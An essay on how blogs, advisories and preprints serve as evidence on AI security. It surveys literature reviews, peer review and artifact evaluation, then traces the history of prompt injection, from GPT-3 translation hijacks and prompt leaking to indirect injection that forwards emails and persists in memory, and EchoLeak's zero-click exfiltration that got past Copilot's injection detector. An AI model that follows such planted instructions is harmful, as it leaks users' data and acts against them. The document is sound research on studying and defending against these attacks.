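# Blogs and other grey literature as sources on AI security, and how to check them

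## What counts as grey literature in AI security

Grey literature is material published outside journals, commercial publishers and peer-reviewed conferences. In AI security, which covers attacks on AI systems and defences against them, it includes blog posts, vendors' notices about flaws, talks, incident reports and papers posted online before review. Researchers and companies often describe an attack first in grey literature, and sometimes only there.

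Claims about an attack can concern existence (it can work at all), generality (it works across systems) or prevalence (it is common in real use). A careful blog post can establish existence, because one genuine success is enough. It usually provides little evidence of generality, since most authors try a handful of products, and almost none of prevalence, which requires data on real use that few bloggers have. A reader who finds an attack only in a blog post may therefore conclude, if the post gives credible detail, that the attack worked on the named system at the time of the test. How confident the reader can be even of that depends partly on who looked at the evidence before release, and the type of document is only a rough guide to who did.

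### Four terms from security

Most of these attacks target language models, programs that generate text in response to text. A language model typically receives its instructions and the material it should work on as one run of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by getting the model to follow instructions in text that it should treat only as data. For example, a person asks an AI assistant to summarise a web page with a soup recipe. The page's owner has added a line asking AI systems to finish with a short poem about penguins, and the assistant includes one in its summary. This is indirect prompt injection, because the instruction came from the page and not from the user. Emails, files and the output of software tools can also carry such instructions.

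A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its training or filters were meant to prevent. For example, a company might train a homework tutor to give hints but never finished answers, and a pupil might find a wording that gets the answer anyway. The user is the attacker here, unlike in the soup case, where the user is the victim.

A proof of concept is a demonstration that an attack works at least once under stated conditions. A screen recording of the soup summary with its poem would qualify, provided the author names the assistant, its version and the date. But the recording doesn't show how often the attack fails, since the author may have needed one try or forty.

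That is why testers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its stated goal, as judged by a stated test. If a tester requests the soup summary 50 times and gets a poem 12 times, the rate is 12/50, or 24%. A tester who accepts any mention of penguins may well report a higher figure than one who insists on a poem. The rate also depends on the unit of counting. Suppose the tester keeps the same assistant and planted line but allows ten tries per page, and counts the page as a success if any try works. If each try has an independent 24% chance of success, the expected rate is 1 − 0.76¹⁰, or about 94%.

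### Three definitions, and where blogs fall

The term "grey literature" comes from librarianship, where it meant documents that libraries wanted but could not easily acquire. *Towards a Prague Definition of Grey Literature* (Schöpfel, 2011) traces the most common definition to a 1997 conference and calls it the Luxembourg definition. Under that definition, grey literature is what governments, universities, businesses and industry produce, in print or electronically, outside the control of commercial publishers. A 2004 conference in New York added that publishing is not the main activity of the body that produced the document.

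A preprint, meaning a research paper that its authors make public before or without peer review, fits this easily. So, on the face of it, does a blog post from a company that sells security software. Schöpfel saw the difficulty, which is that a strict reading turns most of the web grey. He also surveyed specialists on the New York wording. More than 60% of those who answered called it useful and relevant, but only a third thought it precise and suited to new technology, and 11% thought it needed no revision. (Only 108 of the 1,390 people on the mailing list answered, so this is the view of an interested minority.)

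Schöpfel's revision, the Prague definition of 2010, keeps the core of the Luxembourg definition and adds that a document must be protected by intellectual property rights and be good enough for a library or institutional repository to collect and preserve. Copyright covers most blog posts automatically, so whether a post counts as grey literature depends mainly on whether it is good enough to collect and preserve. Schöpfel did not settle whether blogs qualify, and even asked whether blogs and tweets were literature at all.

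Kitchenham, Madeyski and Budgen exclude blogs from grey literature in *How Should Software Engineering Secondary Studies Include Grey Material?* and class them separately as self-published "social media posts". They argue that libraries do not usually collect and preserve blogs, and that a post seldom gives the full account of questions, methods, results and limitations that a reader needs to judge a study. They count preprints as grey literature and name arXiv, a large online repository of research papers, as one place to find them.

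*Benefitting from the Grey Literature in Software Engineering Research* (Garousi, Felderer and colleagues, 2019) defines grey literature most broadly, as any material about software engineering that is neither formally peer-reviewed nor formally published. Applied to AI security, this definition covers both blog posts and preprints. arXiv preprints are also grey under the other two definitions, but Kitchenham and colleagues read the Prague definition as excluding blog posts.

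Anyone who says that a field relies heavily on grey literature, or hardly at all, has to say which definition they used, because the definition changes what the count means. Kamei, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *Grey Literature in Software Engineering*, examined 446 literature reviews and found that 126 of them cited grey literature, defined broadly enough to include social media. Kitchenham and colleagues searched the same results for material that clearly met the Prague conditions and found 103 references: 53 technical reports, 34 theses, 11 white papers and 5 preprints. A few of the web documents and magazine articles may also meet the conditions.

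The choice of definition also affects what researchers admit as evidence, and they still disagree about whether blogs belong in systematic reviews. In Kitchenham's terms, an engineer who writes up an attack on a personal site has produced a social media post. If the engineer puts the same text into a paper's format and arXiv accepts it, it becomes grey literature, even though nobody has rerun the attack. The upload does preserve the text better, and the format may lead the author to describe the method. The broad definition is more useful for AI security because the narrow one excludes many of the documents that a reader most needs to judge.

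### Tiers of control

Within the broad definition, documents differ a good deal in how much control stands behind them. Adams, Smart and Huff (2017), in *Shades of Grey*, sorted them on two scales. Outlet control is the extent to which somebody produces, moderates or edits the content under explicit and open criteria. Source expertise is the extent to which a reader can establish the authority of whoever produced it. Garousi, Felderer and Mäntylä (2017), in *Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews*, adapted the scheme to software, with three tiers:

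- high control: books, magazines, government reports and white papers
- moderate control: annual reports, news articles, presentations, videos, wiki articles and question-and-answer sites
- low control: blogs, emails and tweets

Adams and colleagues point out that tweets from a closed conference of experts might deserve the middle tier or even the top one, and Garousi and colleagues would move a presentation down to the lowest tier if it mainly offers new ideas. Both groups treat the tiers as a continuous range.

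For AI security, the scheme works better as a warning than as a ranking. It puts a vendor's white paper in the top tier even if the vendor wrote it to sell a product, and a post in the bottom tier even if it includes code, model versions and a log of failed attempts. A source can also rate differently on the two scales. A well-known researcher's personal blog has low outlet control but high source expertise, while an anonymous account rates low on both. A low tier means that no editor checked the work before publication, but it doesn't show whether the attack works. Adams and colleagues note that reviewed journals also print mistakes and fraudulent claims.

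### Who checks each kind of document

Checks before release vary by type, and within a type they vary by organisation. The usual arrangements look roughly like this.

| Document | What it is | Who checks it before release |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post | An account by a researcher, engineer or company on a website | On a personal blog, nobody has to; at a company, usually colleagues |
| Advisory | A notice of a vulnerability from a vendor or coordinating body, often with a CVE number (a public identifier) | Usually the vendor's security staff; the number itself does not certify an independent test |
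| Bug bounty report | A finder's report to a company that pays for valid flaws | The company's staff, who usually try to reproduce the flaw before paying; many reports stay private |
| Conference talk | A presentation at a practitioners' event | Often a committee, which may see only a proposal and seldom reruns the demonstration |
| System card | A developer's document on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards | The developer's own staff, sometimes with outside testers for particular parts |
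| Incident report | An account of a failure or attack that took place | The affected organisation, sometimes with outside investigators |
| Preprint | A research paper made public before or without peer review | Repository moderators, for topic and scholarly form |
| Social media post | A short public message or thread | Nobody, as a rule |

In most software firms that publish technical reports or white papers, the author's colleagues almost always look them over first, according to Garousi et al. These reviewers know the author and work for the same employer, whereas academic reviewers are often anonymous and independent, with an editor managing the process. Advisories, system cards and incident reports involve a similar trade-off. The vendor's staff are well placed to confirm a flaw because they can see the logs and source code, but they also have the most to lose from a damaging account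 of it. A bug bounty payment is therefore useful evidence, because the company has paid for a finding it had an interest in rejecting, though the payment concerns only one flaw in one product.

Preprints look like reviewed papers, which makes them easy to overrate. arXiv's page *Volunteer Moderators* explains that moderators make quick checks and that the site posts a submission if they find it acceptable. They look at subject area, likely interest to researchers and scholarly standards. They may decline a paper, but they do not peer review it, and nobody reruns the experiments. The Decoder reported that, in computer science, arXiv began relying on outside peer review to filter review articles and position papers after receiving a large number of AI-generated surveys. That rule does not cover ordinary research preprints, such as a paper describing a new attack.

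### What peer review checks

In peer review, independent experts read a manuscript and advise an editor or conference committee on whether to publish it. They ask whether the work is new, whether the method suits the question and whether the results support the conclusions. They can demand a missing comparison or a more modest claim, but they usually do not repeat the work. Garousi and colleagues note that reviewers examine the output of an author's experience and reasoning but do not see the process behind it. A reviewer of a paper on prompt injection can therefore object to a success rate based on five attempts, but will normally trust that the authors counted the five correctly.

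Security conferences have tried to narrow this gap with artifact evaluation, in which a separate committee examines the code and data behind a paper and awards badges for what it could verify. *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost* (Vansteenhuyse, Bols et al., 2026) reports that all the top-tier security conferences have now introduced it. At the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a "functional" badge means, among other things, that the material runs on machines other than the authors', and a "reproduced" badge means that the committee used it to obtain the paper's main results.

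Reproduction remains optional at one of the largest of these conferences, the security symposium of the computing association USENIX. The 2026 symposium accepts papers only if their artifacts are available. Authors must put the artifacts in permanent storage, not on a personal website or a GitHub page. They may withhold sensitive material, such as an exploit for an unpatched flaw, if the reviewers accept the reason. Authors can also ask for tests of whether the code works and reproduces the published results, but these take place after the final paper is due.

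Many papers are published without evaluators reproducing their results. NDSS (2025) counted 211 technical papers and 63 evaluated artifacts at that year's Network and Distributed System Security Symposium. Evaluators reproduced the results of 45 artifacts, or about one paper in five, according to secartifacts, a site that lists such outcomes. Most of the other papers did not fail an attempt at reproduction, since the 45 were 90% of the artifacts whose authors had requested the reproduction badge. The tally *USENIX Security* lists 150 of 394 artifacts as reproduced in 2025 (38%), down from 99 of 142 (70%) the year before. The drop is probably due more to a change in who took part than to worse research, because USENIX had a compulsory availability check in 2025, which brought in authors who never wanted their results rerun.

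The gap also exists for papers on the attacks that bloggers describe. In a June 2026 copy of the secartifacts list for USENIX Security, *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, on indirect prompt injection, and *Sirens Whisper*, on jailbreaks of models that take spoken commands, have only the availability badge. Neither has a badge showing that a committee reproduced its results. The results may well be right, and the papers may never have been submitted for such a badge.

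Even a "reproduced" badge covers less than a replication, in which people other than the authors run a new test of the claim. The committee uses the authors' own code and data, so it can catch a result that the code does not produce, but it need not try the attack on a different model or against a defender who expects it. Peer review gives a published paper an advantage over a blog post because reviewers scrutinize its method and reasoning. But a post whose code several strangers have run successfully can be better tested on whether the attack works for other people than a paper with only an availability badge.

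## Surveys of the literature and of practitioners

The claim that grey literature is the main source on AI security can mean three different things:

- most documents: grey documents outnumber reviewed papers
- first disclosure: attacks usually appear in grey literature before any reviewed paper describes them
- most used in practice: people who build and defend AI systems rely on grey literature more than on papers

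The most common type of source on an attack may not be the type that disclosed it first or the type that practitioners use. Suppose an engineer first describes an attack in a blog post, academics publish 40 reviewed papers about it over the next two years, and most companies learn of it from a vendor's checklist and use that. Counting documents can show only which type is most common, and only if the people counting also looked for blogs.

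### Four counts

Four reviews of all or part of AI security break their sources down by type. Two were written for the same UK government department. *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI* (Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues) covers the whole field, and *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations* (Garraghan, 2024) collects advice on defending AI systems. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (Mozes, He and colleagues, 2023) surveys criminal uses of language models and ways around their safeguards. *Security Risks and Best Practices of MLOps* (Calefato, Lanubile and Quaranta, 2024) covers machine learning operations (MLOps), the work of deploying models in products and keeping them running.

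| Review | What it counted | Academic or peer-reviewed | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martinez del Rincon and colleagues | Documents on AI security, 2013 to 2023 | 323 of 415 academic (78%) | 41 from standards bodies, 31 industrial, 20 governmental |
| Garraghan | Publications that recommend defences, mostly 2020 to January 2024 | 30 of 67 academic (45%) | 18 governmental, 14 from technology companies, 4 from cross-sector groups, 1 news article or blog |
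| Mozes and colleagues | Scientific works on language models, up to 2023 | Reviewed: 27 of 36 on threats, 20 of 42 on prevention, 3 of 15 on vulnerabilities | The rest had not passed peer review |
| Calefato and colleagues | Sources of practical advice on MLOps security | 1 of 13 academic (8%) | 12 grey |

The two UK studies had the same client and covered overlapping years, yet academic papers made up 78% of one count and 45% of the other. The selection rules explain much of the difference. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues, at Queen's University Belfast, started from about 18,000 publications and filtered the academic ones by relevance and the quality of the journal or conference. Garraghan wanted a good example of each type of defence, so one paper could stand for dozens of similar ones. He also left out documents from standards bodies, while the Belfast team counted 41 of them.

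Neither study shows how many blog posts exist. The Belfast team looked for non-academic material with three searches that paired "AI security" with words such as "white papers", "standards" and "tools", but not "blog". Their academic search terms did not include "prompt injection" or "jailbreak", and most of the academic papers they analysed concern image recognition. Their 78% describes an older field, the study of doctored images and tampered training data, so it is poor evidence about attacks on chatbots.

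The count of 31 industrial documents also understates what companies contribute, because the team filed companies' conference papers under academic work. When the team counted by author instead, they credited industry with 28% of the 415 documents.

Garraghan put only one of the 67 publications in his report under news articles and blogs, though he may have counted posts on company blogs under technology companies, so the true number of posts may be higher. Blogs are much more prominent in his list of 23 reported attacks on AI systems in production, where at least six entries cite a blog post. Two of these posts are by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, on chatbots that could leak users' data. Another is by the developers of PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, on a malicious software package.

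Six of 23 is 26%, which suggests that blogs matter more for attacks on real products than for defences. But the list is small, and Garraghan chose the entries by his own judgement of relevance. Most are demonstrations, and under a third are real incidents. The source he cites for an attack also may not be where it first appeared.

Mozes and colleagues compared reviewed with unreviewed scientific works. The reviewed share was 75% for harmful uses of language models, 48% for preventive measures and 20% for vulnerabilities, mainly prompt injection and jailbreaks. The age of the topics probably explains much of the difference, since the works on harmful uses go back to 2004 and those on vulnerabilities only to 2019. Some of the 12 unreviewed works on vulnerabilities may also have passed review since 2023. Mozes and colleagues chose the works from their own knowledge of the field, and only 15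 of them were on vulnerabilities.

Within those limits, the figures suggest that early research on prompt injection and jailbreaks was largely preprints, which are grey literature. The figures don't measure the number of blog posts, because the authors mainly set out to map the scientific literature. They contrast their work with a survey of ChatGPT's security by Gupta and colleagues, which they say draws mainly on news articles and blog posts.

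The review by Calefato and colleagues has the highest share of grey sources. It is a multivocal literature review, a systematic review that searches grey literature as well as formally published papers. They used Google for grey sources and Google Scholar for academic ones, found 60 candidates and kept 13, only one of which was academic. They then followed references and citations to look for more academic papers, but found none that qualified. The one academic paper supports only two of the 15 risks in their results, so a review limited to academic work would have missed the other 13 risks.

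Calefato and colleagues got this result partly because they included only sources with practical advice on securing a machine learning pipeline, which academic papers seldom give. The vast majority of academic papers in the Belfast sample contained no specific guidance.

The 12 grey sources may not be independent. Two have titles about seven "layers" of MLOps security, and another two have nearly identical titles about "MLSecOps" at scale. Judging by their titles, most of the 12 offer general advice rather than report a particular attack. The 12 to 1 split is therefore decent evidence that operational advice appears mainly in grey literature, at least as of early 2024, but much weaker evidence about where attacks first appear.

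### How search rules remove blogs

Some reviews exclude practitioners' work by design. Chu (2026) is unusually open about this in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, which covers AI systems that plan and act through software tools. Chu retrieved 1,634 records from IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library, arXiv and Google Scholar, and kept 116 papers. Papers from leading conferences qualified regardless of how often they had been cited, while preprints from before 2025 needed at least 20 citations.

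Chu states that this method systematically excludes talks at DEF CON and Black Hat, two large conferences for hackers and security practitioners, as well as vendor advisories and red-team reports, in which testers play the attacker. It also favours formal venues over industry work in preprints and blog posts. Because the search rules favour academic work, the 116 papers cannot show that agent security is an academic field.

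The exclusions also make it harder to tell whether an apparent gap in defences is real. Chu sorted attacks and defences into 28 combinations, according to which part of an agent they concern and how long an attack takes to show, and found no defence for seven of them. But the corpus contains only 18 papers mainly about defences, and Chu warns that these are not a list of what companies have deployed. A company may well have built a defence for one of the seven and described it only on its blog, or not published it at all.

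Chu excludes practitioner reports on principle but admitted two because other papers cited them. One, from the AI company Anthropic, was about an espionage campaign that used AI, and the other was about a flaw in a browser extension. Chu treats both as real-world confirmation that attackers exploit the weaknesses the survey describes.

Searching practitioner venues does not solve the problem by itself. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) also reviews attacks on agents. Its title stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review common in computer security. The search covered Black Hat, DEF CON, and technical blogs from model developers and security firms. It found about 100 candidates, of which about 40 were read in full, but the final corpus contains only a few technical blogs.

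Two rules in that review count against blogs. It excludes purely anecdotal posts, which is sensible if the aim is to collect reliable evidence. It also grades sources from A to D by type, and puts industry reports and other grey literature at D, below preprints at C. So a carefully documented post gets no credit for its detail, as with the tiers of control.

Another rule matters more for establishing who disclosed an attack first. Where sources overlapped, Dehghantanha cited the most recent or definitive one and dropped older work that stronger studies had superseded. If a blogger reported an attack in March and a conference paper measured it properly in November, the review would keep the paper and might drop the post. This is a good way to find the best evidence on an attack, but it can lose the record of who described it first. Establishing that requires tracing each attack through dated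 cases.

### The audit of 932 arXiv papers

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, had a different aim, which was to check whether standard tests of language models cover the known attacks. They started with 932 arXiv papers from 2023 to mid-2026, taken from a database maintained by Promptfoo. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the papers and extracted 6,366 mentions of attacks. After the authors merged different names for the same thing, 2,521 distinct attacks remained. (One well-known jailbreak method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, appeared under 29 names.)

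The survey sorted these using 507 categories, 430 for types of attack and 77 for methods of generating attacks. Of the 507, 401 contained at least one attack from the papers and 106 were empty.

The authors added the 106 empty categories themselves, as placeholders. They drew on the security literature and on threat-model reasoning, which means working out what an attacker could try from what a system accepts and can do. Their examples include instructions hidden in audio and in calendar invitations. They do not break the 106 down by source, so some may come from blogs, some from papers outside the corpus, and some may not be based on anyone's experience. This is the main reason 106 can't be read as the number of techniques that practitioners described and academics missed.

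An empty category also doesn't show that arXiv has no paper on the subject. Iyer and colleagues checked their corpus against another survey's reference list, which included 26 arXiv papers on attacks within the database's scope. The corpus contained eight of them. The techniques in the other 18 still appeared in the corpus because other papers cited them. This suggests that the corpus covers well-known attacks, but it may miss an obscure one that only a single paper describes.

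The extraction was imperfect too. In a sample checked by hand, the model had found 76 of 85 attacks, and it tended to miss the lesser-known ones. Some attacks may fall in a neighbouring category, as the paper acknowledges for doctored video that makes a model generate far too much text.

The figure of 106 could also be too low as a count of techniques that blogs disclosed first. A category counts as filled if any paper mentions an attack of that type, even if the paper took it from a blog. If a hobbyist posts a jailbreak on a forum and a university team tests it a year later, the audit records an attack from the academic literature. Any number of the 401 filled categories could have started this way, so 106 is neither a minimum nor a maximum.

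The audit also does not show that 932 papers are grey literature, because arXiv holds many papers that conferences have also reviewed and accepted. Iyer and colleagues do not separate these from the rest.

The audit is more useful for showing which attacks academics study. Jailbreaks came up in 712 papers, prompt injection in 192 and attacks that slow or disable a service in only 49. Practitioners' reports may therefore be more useful on disruption and runaway costs, which fewer papers cover, though the audit didn't look at such reports. All four authors work at the security company Palo Alto Networks, which has a commercial interest in showing that existing tests leave gaps. They released their data and code, so others can check the sorting.

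### What practitioners use

The evidence on what practitioners rely on is weaker than the evidence on numbers. Calefato and colleagues write that practitioners often lack the time or expertise to access academic publications and so rely mainly on grey literature. They base this on work by Garousi and others about software engineering in general, and did not measure what AI security staff read.

Frameworks, which are structured guides to risks and defences, offer some indirect evidence. They come from bodies such as the US standards institute NIST, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks. All of them are grey literature in the broad sense. Garraghan found that their recommendations overlap considerably and that they cite one another in several cases, so a company that consults three frameworks may in effect be relying on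 one source.

According to Garraghan, many of the technical defences in the major frameworks are supported only by academic experiments, and their effectiveness in real products is inferred. An engineer who follows such a framework is using grey literature, but the evidence for its advice may be in an academic paper.

Evidence on attacks seems to come more from practice. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues describe it as based on observations of real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups.

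The Belfast team also found that academic defences mostly remain prototypes. Even the published toolkits require expert knowledge, and the team found no evidence that anybody had deployed these defences. Companies may still have deployed them, because the team used only public sources and companies seldom announce how they protect a system. But the findings fit the idea that engineers get their working knowledge from sources other than academic research.

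### What practitioners say about attacks

Studies of people help explain the gap between papers and practice. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that academics and practitioners worry about different attacks. Gradients are mathematical quantities that someone with full knowledge of a model can use to alter an input so that the model gives a wrong output. The paper's authors include staff of Meta, Norton and Robust Intelligence as well as academics.

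"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" analysed all 88 papers on attacks on machine learning, or defences against them, published at the four top security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks, 63% focused on computer vision and 80% ran their experiments on benchmarks. The paper argues that real attackers mostly use simple tactics and guesswork, and that red teams, too, often get in through security gaps unrelated to machine learning.

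Apruzzese and colleagues also summarise earlier studies of practitioners:

- Kumar and colleagues (2020) surveyed 28 companies. Most participants did not know how to respond, and they worried mainly about poisoning, which means tampering with training data.
- Boenisch and colleagues (2021) found that many developers had never thought about securing their models.
- Bieringer and colleagues (2022) interviewed developers and concluded that most lacked the understanding to secure systems in production, although a third felt insecure about attacks.
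- Grosse and colleagues (2022) asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures, and the general response was "Why do so?"

Practitioners may have given these answers because they had weighed the risk and found it small, or because they didn't know enough to judge it. Apruzzese and colleagues lean towards the first explanation. They cite the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked why his firm should prioritize this kind of attack when so many others already get past detectors. He asked this in a Twitter thread, so their argument about research and practice depends partly on grey literature. The answers that Boenisch, Bieringer and their colleagues collected fit the second explanation better. Each explanation is probably true of different people, since a security company's head of AI knows far more about attacks than a typical developer.

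The answers are also old, dating from 2020 to 2022, before chatbots and agents became common in companies. Many developers would probably answer differently now. The finding about simple tactics is less dated, since prompt injection, for example, often requires only ordinary text.

According to Iyer and colleagues, Grosse and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 practitioners and found that academic research often assumes attackers have more access than they really do.

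### Why practitioners publish outside journals

The studies that Apruzzese and colleagues summarise are about threats and defences, and do not explain why someone chooses a blog over a journal. The explanations that follow are therefore largely inference, though some facts support each one.

Simple attacks fit badly into academic papers. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues note that the top security and AI conferences expect theoretical contributions and pay less attention to implementation and deployment. If an engineer finds that a planted sentence makes an assistant forward private email, the finding is urgent for the assistant's users, but a reviewer may see it as one more example of a known weakness. Many such findings probably go to blogs because they are important but not new enough. Reviewers' tastes may be shifting, however, as Apruzzese and colleagues saw a growing number of papers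 in which the attacker ignores the model and attacks another part of the system.

Many commercial systems are closed, so users cannot inspect their code or components. Others are invisible, meaning that the people they affect may not know whether a model acted on their input. Apruzzese and colleagues give Facebook's spam defences as an example. Facebook's system is more complex than the one that academic papers on evading spam filters usually assume, in which a single model reads a post and blocks or allows it, and the sender sees the result at once.

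Academics often assume a target that is much easier to attack than a real product. In the Belfast sample, 60% of the papers on attacks assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the model, and 25% assumed that the attacker could easily interfere with its training. A company's own security staff don't need such assumptions, because they can look at the logs, and outside testers can at least try the product as customers get it. Both groups can therefore report things that a university laboratory would struggle to reproduce. This explains why practitioners have distinctive findings, but only partly explains why they publish them on blogs.

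Speed is the most obvious advantage of a blog, but the evidence that people choose blogs for this reason is circumstantial. The corpus of Iyer and colleagues contains three papers from the first half of 2023 and 305 from the first half of 2026, although the database behind it may favour recent work. Chu observes that several surveys stopped collecting papers in 2023 or 2024. They therefore missed the security flaws of the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools. A paper that is slow to appear can also describe a product that no longer exists. If a vendor fixes a flaw after three months and a conference takes nine months to review and publish the paper, readers learn of the attack six months after it stopped working.

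Speed can't fully explain why people choose a blog over arXiv, because a preprint is nearly as quick to publish. They may want to reach engineers, if engineers really do lack the time and expertise for academic papers. They may also want to save effort, since a post needs no survey of related work or comparison with earlier methods. Without these, it is harder for a reader to tell whether an attack is new or how it compares with others.

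Incentives probably differ more by job than by sector. Companies took part in about a quarter of the academic papers, and the Belfast team found 14 papers with authors from Google, 10 from IBM and 9 from Microsoft. Those authors presumably work mostly in research groups, where papers help their careers. Consultants and product engineers gain less from a paper and perhaps more from a post that clients and employers will read.

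Security companies have a commercial interest in publishing striking attacks, which also serve as advertising. Garraghan, for example, was chief executive of the AI security company Mindgard when he wrote his review for the UK government. This interest favours attacks that sound alarming and that the company's product can stop, though it does not make a finding false.

Limits on disclosure affect what practitioners publish and how much detail they give. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues found that only a handful of companies, such as Meta, had reported attacks on AI systems they had deployed. In Garraghan's list of attacks, 40% of the information on remedies was missing. He assumed that the organisations had probably acted but not disclosed it.

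Their likely reasons are that a full account can embarrass the company, expose customers or show attackers how the defences work. Bloggers can choose how much to leave out, whereas academic reviewers are likely to ask for the missing method. This explanation is also an inference. The people who see real attacks most clearly are often the least free to describe them, so some attacks probably appear in neither blogs nor academic papers.

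## Single demonstrations in blog posts and advisories

When practitioners publish an attack, their evidence is often one demonstration, such as a screenshot or a short exchange with a chatbot. One success can show that an attack is possible, but only if the attacker's text caused the output and an outsider could have created the same conditions. The demonstration shows much less if someone first turned off a safety filter. A careful author runs the same request without the attacker's text to check that the odd behaviour disappears.

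A single success gives almost no information about the success rate. If an author tries an attack once and it works, the true rate could still be as low as 5%, since an attack with that rate works on the first try one time in 20.

### How prompt injection became public

The documented history of prompt injection starts on 3 May 2022, when the AI company Preamble privately emailed OpenAI about a flaw in GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI then sold to developers. Text inside a classification task could override the task's instructions. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and ideas for reducing the risk on 19 May. OpenAI's confirmation of receipt does not show that it reproduced the attack or thought it serious.

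Preamble's staff and a researcher at Tufts University then wrote what seems to be the first public account, a preprint that went online on 5 September, titled *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2022). They wrote 40 prompts that told a model to ignore its classification task and give a wrong label. For GPT-3 they showed one screenshot, in which the model gave the wrong label a probability nearly 14 percentage points higher than the right one.

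The first paper gave success rates only for three older models, 42.5% for BERT and 67.5% for both RoBERTa and ALBERT. These models fill in missing words and are not designed to follow instructions, so they may have just repeated a word from the attack text. For the model that developers were using, the paper offered the same type of evidence as a blog post.

The attack became widely known a week later, when Riley Goodside, a data scientist, posted examples on Twitter in which he asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the request and output a taunt. GPT-3 followed that instruction even when Goodside's request warned that the text might contain a trick. The Decoder reproduces the tweet with the date 12 September, but a blog post from the same day says he posted it "yesterday", probably because of time zones.

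In the blog post *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the British programmer Simon Willison (2022) named the attack and explained why Goodside's examples mattered. Developers were building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed and sending GPT-3 the result as one piece of text. Willison compared this to SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command, and the input contains a command of its own. He also showed that injected text could make GPT-3 reveal the developer's instructions, which a company might want to keep secret.

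Sending the command and the data separately is a good defence against SQL injection in databases, and Willison hoped for something similar for language models. In April 2023 he added a note to the post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current designs. He also recorded a workaround that Goodside had proposed and how another user bypassed it. Informal checking like this can be very fast, at least when the attack is simple and anyone can try it.

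On 15 September a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer tweets about remote work. Users soon made it reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president. The attack had now worked on a live product as well as a test page. NCC Group, a security consultancy, later wrote that people were exploiting the weakness mostly for fun, so the episode is poor evidence about criminal use.

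Preamble made its emails public on 22 September. The next day its researcher Jon Cefalu claimed the discovery in a comment under a blog post by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2022). The most direct evidence is pictures of the emails on Preamble's site, but the company has edited that page since, as it recommends an NCC Group paper from December 2022. The September preprint is better evidence. It mentions a report to OpenAI, and arXiv dated it before Goodside's posts, when there was little credit to compete for. The preprint supports the claim of an earlier private report, though not the exact day, and somebody else may have noticed the problem before Preamble did.

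*Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) traces the term "prompt injection" to the posts by Willison and Preamble. A preprint had already described the attack, but blogs named it and made engineers aware of it.

### What the first papers added

*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) measured how often the attack worked on GPT-3. The paper went online on 17 November 2022 and won an award at a workshop on machine learning safety. Perez and Ribeiro took 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications and tried two attacks on each: goal hijacking, which tries to make the model print a phrase the attacker chose, and prompt leaking, which tries to make it print the developer's instructions.

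The headline success rates were 58.6% for hijacking and 23.6% for leaking, but small changes had large effects:

- With a harmless target phrase, hijacking worked 70.0% of the time.
- With a different wording of the request, leaking worked only 2.9% of the time.
- Across five versions of GPT-3, hijacking rates ranged from 13.8% to 58.6%, and the newest version was the easiest to hijack.

A screenshot in a blog post could have come from any of these conditions. The posts had already shown that the attack worked, so the paper's main contribution was to show what its success rate depended on.

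In these experiments the attacker was the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the user is the victim. The preprint appeared in February 2023, and a revision added tests with GPT-4, which was released that March.

Greshake and colleagues built mock applications with tools such as search, email and memory. In one demonstration, an email assistant read a message containing a planted instruction and forwarded the message to everyone in the user's address book. In another, a planted instruction stayed in the assistant's memory and took effect again in a new session. They also attacked Microsoft's Bing Chat, using pages stored on their own computer so that no member of the public would see the planted text.

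This paper reports no success rates. Greshake and colleagues leave that measurement to future work, explaining that the rate would depend on what users ask and how a conversation develops. They say their prompts often worked on the first attempt, but don't give a count. They also report that instructions hidden in code comments affected the programming assistant GitHub Copilot much less when the code was part of a larger program. The paper adds a new type of attack, a taxonomy and public code, but its demonstrations show only that the attacks are possible. The published version, *Not What You've Signed Up For*, is dated 30 November 2023, nine months after the preprint.

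Greshake and colleagues told OpenAI and Microsoft about the attacks. They said that whether the weakness counted as a new vulnerability was a "grey area", because people already knew that prompts could steer language models. They could not test Microsoft 365 Copilot because they had no access to it.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions by searching a company's emails, files and chats. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal data through it by sending one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak.

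The attack combined several weaknesses. The attacker's email contained instructions written for Copilot. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with confidential material and follow the instructions. It would then put some of that material in a web address that the software contacted automatically, sending the data to the attacker. This was a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to click on anything. Reddy and Gujral note in *EchoLeak* that the attack also had to get past Microsoft's detector for injected prompts and its removal of suspicious links.

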